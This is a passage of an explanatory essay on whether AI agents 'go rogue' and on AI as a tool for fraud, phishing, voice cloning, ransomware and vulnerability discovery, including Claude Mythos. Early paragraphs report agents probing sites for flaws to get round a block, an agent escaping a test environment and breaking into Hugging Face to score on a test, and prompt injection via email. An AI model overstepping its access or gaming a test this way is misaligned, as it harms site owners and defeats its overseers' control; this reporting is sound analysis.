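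Schneier complains that the popular press, by writing that agents are "going rogue", excuses the people who prompt them. He doesn't mention Newman. He supports his complaint with a report by the research firm Transluce on OpenAI's agents. In June 2026, agents looking for a statistic on the cost of skin medicines were blocked by an Australian government health site. They probed the site for flaws, then downloaded the file from a test server instead. Headline writers called this a rogue agent's hack, although the file had been public all along.

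Schneier is right that somebody set these agents a task and gave them the means to pursue it so persistently, but he plays down the hacking too much. He writes that there was "no actual hacking" in the American cases, which is true if hacking means gaining access. But agents trying to fetch a photograph also sent seven probes for vulnerabilities to a University of New Mexico library site. If a student had done that, the university would have called it attempted hacking, even if the student only wanted a photograph.

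Other cases support him more strongly. An agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get a good score on a cybersecurity test. Scientific American notes that "rogue" suggests rebellion or malice, and quotes the academic Alan Woodward's view that the agent wasn't really running amok. It was doing its task far too thoroughly. Calling MJ Rathbun "rogue" would shift blame away from the operator, who left the agent running for six days after the article appeared. Schneier's own February headline for that story, *Malicious AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026), puts the blame on the machine at least as firmly as "rogue" does.

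There is still a decent case for the phrase "went rogue". Yue gave the right instruction and the agent acted against it, so blaming the prompter would be unfair, and readers quickly understand from "went rogue" that the person in charge had lost control. Calling an agent rogue doesn't have to excuse anyone. When newspapers write about a rogue trader, readers still ask why the bank gave one employee so much money and so little supervision. A headline about an agent *designed* not to go rogue even implies that bad behaviour is a design fault, which is close to Schneier's view. His preferred term, "genie behavior", has a similar weakness to "rogue", since a genie also has a will of its own.

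"Going rogue" is least accurate as a description of prompt injection. Help Net Security uses the phrase for both injection and gradual drift, but an agent that follows a hidden instruction in an email is obeying an attacker, and calling the agent rogue leaves the attacker out. Schneier would probably object most to that omission, since he worries much more about human hackers equipped with AI than about AI acting alone.

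## AI as a tool for fraud and hacking

Human attackers use AI mainly to deceive people, write malicious software and find vulnerabilities. One crime can involve all three. A criminal might clone an executive's voice to get an employee's password, use a newly discovered flaw to move from that account to the company's servers, and then run software that locks the files. The defences differ, though, because a software update can fix a flaw in a server but can't stop an employee from believing a cloned voice.

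### Marking photographs at capture

Newman's 2019 camera story is about deception with images. In it, Nasir Memon, one of the New York University researchers, said that "you have to go close to the source where the image is captured".

A camera's sensor records raw light readings, which software turns into a photograph by working out the colours, reducing the noise and compressing the result. The NYU team used AI for this step and had it leave small, deliberate artifacts in the picture, which a second program checks for signs of editing. According to Digital Trends, the check still worked on shrunken images, which had confused earlier methods. This matters because websites routinely shrink the photographs people upload.

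NYU Tandon's *A.I. cameras of the future could help prevent fake photos* reports that accuracy at spotting fakes rose from 45% to 90%. The first figure is odd, since random guessing between real and altered would get 50%. Perhaps the software had to name the type of edit, or perhaps 45% was the share of altered images it caught. The improvement is large either way, but the team measured it on a laboratory prototype, with nobody trying to forge the artifacts.

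Digital Trends reports that the method's artifacts degrade the picture, while Biometric Update's *Researchers develop “digital watermarks” to detect deepfakes* reports no loss of quality. Both could be roughly right, because a fainter mark is less visible but also harder to detect.

Axios' *A digital breadcrumb trail for deepfakes* (2019) describes three start-ups that were already trying other ways to authenticate images at capture. Truepic wanted phone hardware to log each photo the instant someone took it, Amber sent an encrypted record of each clip to a blockchain, and Serelay saved about 100 readings from the phone's sensors, such as location and air pressure. All three said that widespread built-in verification was years away. Seven years later, DW's *How camera sensors and AI could help detect deepfakes* (2026) featured a team in Basel that was still developing a sensor to watermark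 every image.

Even a perfect mark would only prove that a camera took the picture. Someone could photograph a deepfake on a good screen with a camera that adds the mark, and the picture would carry a genuine mark.

### The Singapore phishing test

Phishing emails have no equivalent of the camera, since anyone can type one. In August 2021 a team from Singapore's Government Technology Agency presented a test of whether AI could write them. Lim, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Turing in a Box*, describe a process with four steps:

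1. The team gave a target's LinkedIn profile, tweets or blog posts to Humantic AI, a personality-analysis service for recruiters and salespeople.
2. They turned its output into plain instructions, such as advice to be formal and objective with this person.
3. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, wrote an email from those instructions.
4. A person corrected the result.

GPT-3's emails needed editing. One asked an employee to fill in a privacy form and included a plausible reference to Singapore's data protection law. It also contained an invented link and a deadline that had passed years before. But GPT-3 cost six cents per thousand tokens, so a 300-word email cost two or three cents before editing.

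The team compared these emails with human-written ones in three authorised exercises. SC Media's *AI-as-a-service tools craft spear-phishing emails with minimal human input* reports that the AI emails did significantly better in two exercises and very slightly worse in the third.

The test was small. McBride (2021), in *Linked*, quotes a news report that put the number of colleagues at 200. The team's slides list three exercises, with 25, 117 and 10 targets per method. With ten targets, one extra click changes the click rate by ten percentage points.

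The claim about personalised emails is weaker still. Only the first stage of each exercise, mass phishing, had a human comparison. The second stage used spearphishing, or messages tailored to one recipient, and went to only five, ten and two people in the three exercises. SC Media quotes a team member as saying that with personalisation the AI reached "up to 60% clicks in the first engagement". That was three people out of five, which is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. The second stage also targeted people the first had identified as susceptible, so they might have clicked on a generic email too.

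The researchers acknowledged two more limits, according to Schneier on Security. The targets had similar jobs in the same region, and office insiders produced both sets of emails. An outsider would have found it harder to strike the right tone.

A later test had the opposite result. SecurityWeek reports that in a 2023 IBM study, 14% of recipients clicked on a phishing email written by a human and 11% on one written by ChatGPT. IBM's Snow Carruthers attributed this to people's better grasp of emotion, though she expected AI to improve. The human writer's skill may also matter, since a professional social engineer is much harder to outdo than an average criminal.

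Schneier's point about scale doesn't depend on who wins such contests. If a message costs $c$ to prepare and send, works with probability $p$ and brings in $v$ when it works, sending it pays on average when

$$pv > c.$$

Suppose a tailored phishing email takes an hour of work, worth $20, and one in a hundred succeeds. The attacker then has to take more than $2,000 from each victim to profit. If AI reduces the cost of each email to 20 cents, anything over $20 is profitable, so attackers can target people who weren't worth the effort before. More recent research supports this. Language models gathered background information on participants that was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and the researchers estimated that AI could make phishing large groups up to 50 times as profitable.

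The Singapore team also looked for a way to detect AI-written emails, using a language model's tendency to choose likely words. In the team's samples, human writers used words outside the model's top 100 predictions about seven times as often as GPT-3 did. Lim and colleagues called such detectors brittle because they depend on which model wrote the text. A legitimate email about a privacy form is also fairly predictable, so a strict filter would probably block a lot of real office mail.

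### Cloned voices

A voice deepfake is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, and it exploits a stronger kind of trust than an email does. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes how systems such as VALL-E (2023) came to need only a few seconds of recorded speech to imitate a voice. VALL-E works much like a language model. It converts the recording into tokens, then predicts the tokens that would follow if the same person read a new text aloud.

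Observers disagreed at first about how much harm voice-cloning scams were doing. Mollman's *Scammers are using voice-cloning A.I. tools to sound like victims' relatives* (March 2023) reported that criminals were successfully phoning people in the voices of relatives who seemed to need money urgently. Ten months later, Bradley's *Audio Deepfakes* (2024), from an American law firm, reported that many experts thought successful scams were still relatively rare. The best systems could copy a voice from three seconds of audio, but the programs most people could get needed ten minutes or more.

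These accounts are compatible. A frightened grandparent on a bad phone line doesn't examine a voice closely, so a crude copy could succeed even when such calls were a small part of all fraud.

Later cases undermined the experts' reassurance. Early in 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other executives, and followed an instruction to wire $25.6 million. AARP's *With AI, a New Breed of Scammers Can Impersonate Almost Anyone* reports that the executives' faces and voices were all computer-generated. The same year, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice targeted voters during the US primaries.

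By October 2025 the technique had become part of ordinary hacking. Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025) reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks had seen criminals use AI audio and video to pose as employees, call company help desks to get access, and then deploy ransomware. Fooling a help-desk worker is probably easier than fooling a relative, because the worker may never have heard the real employee speak.

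The 2026 survey concludes that methods for detecting AI voices lag behind those for images and video. The scale of the fraud is also hard to measure, since victims often can't tell whether the caller used AI or was just a good mimic. For now, the best defence is to hang up and ring the person on a known number. This works however good the imitation is, and would probably have saved the Hong Kong company its money.

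### Ransomware that writes itself

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was a large business before chatbots existed. Gangs such as Maze and LockBit added "double extortion", stealing the files before locking them and threatening to publish them. Some gangs rent their software to other criminals. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) attributes 44% of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022 to LockBit.

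In August 2025 the security company ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Its researchers had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. Briefly's *Here's how ransomware crims are abusing AI tools* quotes ESET's Anton Cherepanov as saying, "for now, it looks like proof-of-concept".

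Cherepanov was right. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* identifies PromptLock as a prototype from the school's researchers, led by doctoral student Md Raz. They called it Ransomware 3.0, and it had no victims.

Ordinary ransomware arrives with its code already written, so antivirus software can look for that code. The NYU program instead carries instructions in plain language. Once on the victim's computer, it sends them to a freely available language model, which writes scripts to examine the files, picks the ones worth attacking and drafts a ransom note tailored to the victim. Because the scripts differ each time, antivirus software has less to match. But the program has to reach a model, and defenders can look for that connection or for the instructions.

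The same month, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a real campaign in which criminals used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to extort 17 organisations. In *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, Schneier (2025) highlights that Claude decided which data to steal, studied the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote threats to suit each victim's psychology. He called this scary and a significant improvement on what was possible a few years earlier.

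In August 2025, criminals were already selling ransomware that AI had helped to write, but ransomware that directed its own attack existed only as a university project. That project, PromptLock, attacked nobody. The campaign against the 17 organisations was a real attack, but it relied on stolen data and the threat of exposure rather than ransomware. Anthropic also caught a criminal using Claude to develop, market and distribute several variants of ransomware, which is better evidence that AI-generated ransomware was in circulation.

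That changed in less than a year. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an attack called JadePuffer. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), a single hacker used AI agents to write exploit code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), citing another security company, NCC Group, reports that humans chose the target and set up the infrastructure, and that the attack got in through a critical flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The flaw's catalogue number dates from 2025, so an update would presumably have blocked the AI agents just as it would a human attacker.

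Most of the other evidence from 2026 is about speed and bargaining power. Axios reports that a lone hacker used AI to carry out well-known attacks on cloud systems in 72 hours instead of the usual weeks. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes extortion groups such as FulcrumSec using AI to gain leverage over their victims. This makes sense, because thieves often steal far more documents than they could read, and a model can search them for whatever the victim would pay most to hide.

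These reports come mainly from companies that sell security products, and they describe striking cases. NCC Group counted 894 ransomware victims on leak listings in July 2026, 22% more than in June, but one month's rise can't be attributed to AI. Axios reported in 2025 that 80% of the ransomware rental groups one firm watched were offering "automation or other AI tools", which could include ordinary software.

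Anthropic published a longer misuse report in September 2026. *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which agents increasingly did the reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft, while humans selected targets, set goals and reviewed the important results. JadePuffer had the same division of labour. According to the summary, propaganda campaigns using AI also produced huge amounts of content but often got little genuine engagement. Producing content in bulk therefore doesn't guarantee success, though a fraudster needs only a few replies rather than the audience a propagandist needs.

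### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model could find vulnerabilities in important software and turn them into working exploits without expert guidance. Its best-known find was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also reported thousands of other serious flaws.

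This mattered in large part because of exploits. Somebody who knows that a program mishandles a certain file still has to work out how to use that flaw to take control of the computer, which can take an expert weeks. A model that can both find a flaw and write the exploit gives defenders less time between the flaw's discovery and an attack.

Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Mozilla's Firefox fixes were an early result. But a few people in a private Discord channel reportedly got access on the day of the announcement, using details from the Mercor data breach.

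Outside tests supported much of what Anthropic said about Mythos's ability. Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, though only in some runs. Early users of Mythos and of a rival OpenAI model said the gains were in speed and scale, and they hadn't seen new kinds of hacking. The models worked best with experienced staff and could be expensive to run.

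David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought Anthropic was solving the wrong problem. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*. Companies already have many flaws they don't fix, and over 99% of the ones Mythos had found were still unpatched. Lindner added that Mythos does little to stop criminals who impersonate a boss or an IT worker. The investor Marc Andreessen questioned Anthropic's motive, suggesting it might simply lack the computing power for a general release.

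Others questioned the evidence. In Anthropic's test of exploits for Firefox flaws, Mythos achieved full control in 72.4% of attempts. An independent researcher pointed out that the test used an imitation of the browser with some protections missing, and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws. Almost every success also relied on the same two bugs, and without them the rate fell below 5%. In another test, all eight open models identified one of the headline flaws that Mythos had found. That result is harder to interpret, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

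The best reply accepts much of this. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* calls Mythos "a real but incremental step". Even if last year's models could have found the same flaws, models from five years ago couldn't, and people who compare each model only with the one before it will miss how far the field has moved. Zach Lewis, a university security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez also interviewed, said that an attacker no longer needs to understand software, because an agent can do that part. This answers Lindner fairly well, because unfixed flaws that are tolerable while few people can exploit them become dangerous when many can.

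Lindner's point about repairs still holds, and the Schneier essay suggests where it matters most. Phones, browsers and large internet services can receive updates quickly, so their defenders should eventually have the advantage. Fridges, cars and industrial equipment may never get an update, so the essay recommends putting them behind a strict firewall. In large cloud systems, where thousands of services interact, it is hard to tell real flaws from false alarms, and the essay recommends giving each component only the access it needs. It predicts a few years of constant hacks before the situation stabilizes.

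Many more people have since gained access to this kind of model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5 with more safeguards. When Fable's filters flag a request about hacking, a less capable model answers instead. The government's ban that month cut customers off from both models for a few weeks. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Such safeguards only restrict people who use Anthropic's service. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected open-source and Chinese developers to match Mythos's hacking ability within six to twelve months. Lindner, who disagreed with the company on many other points, predicted a Chinese version in five or six months.

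Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. By May, the first 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. In September, the security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that only 10% of the flaws Mythos had discovered had been publicly disclosed and developers had fixed fewer than 1%. Some of the backlog may be less urgent than it looks, since Mythos rated about 90% of the flaws it found as high severity, while the software's maintainers put the share nearer 60%. But people still have to check each report and write most of the repairs, and many open source projects rely on volunteers.

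In October Anthropic began offering free scans to open source projects that sign up. No human reviews the reports before they go out. Anthropic argues that its models' reports, which were mostly poor at the start of 2026, are now much better. If that's true, the scans will help, but each report still gives a maintainer something else to check.
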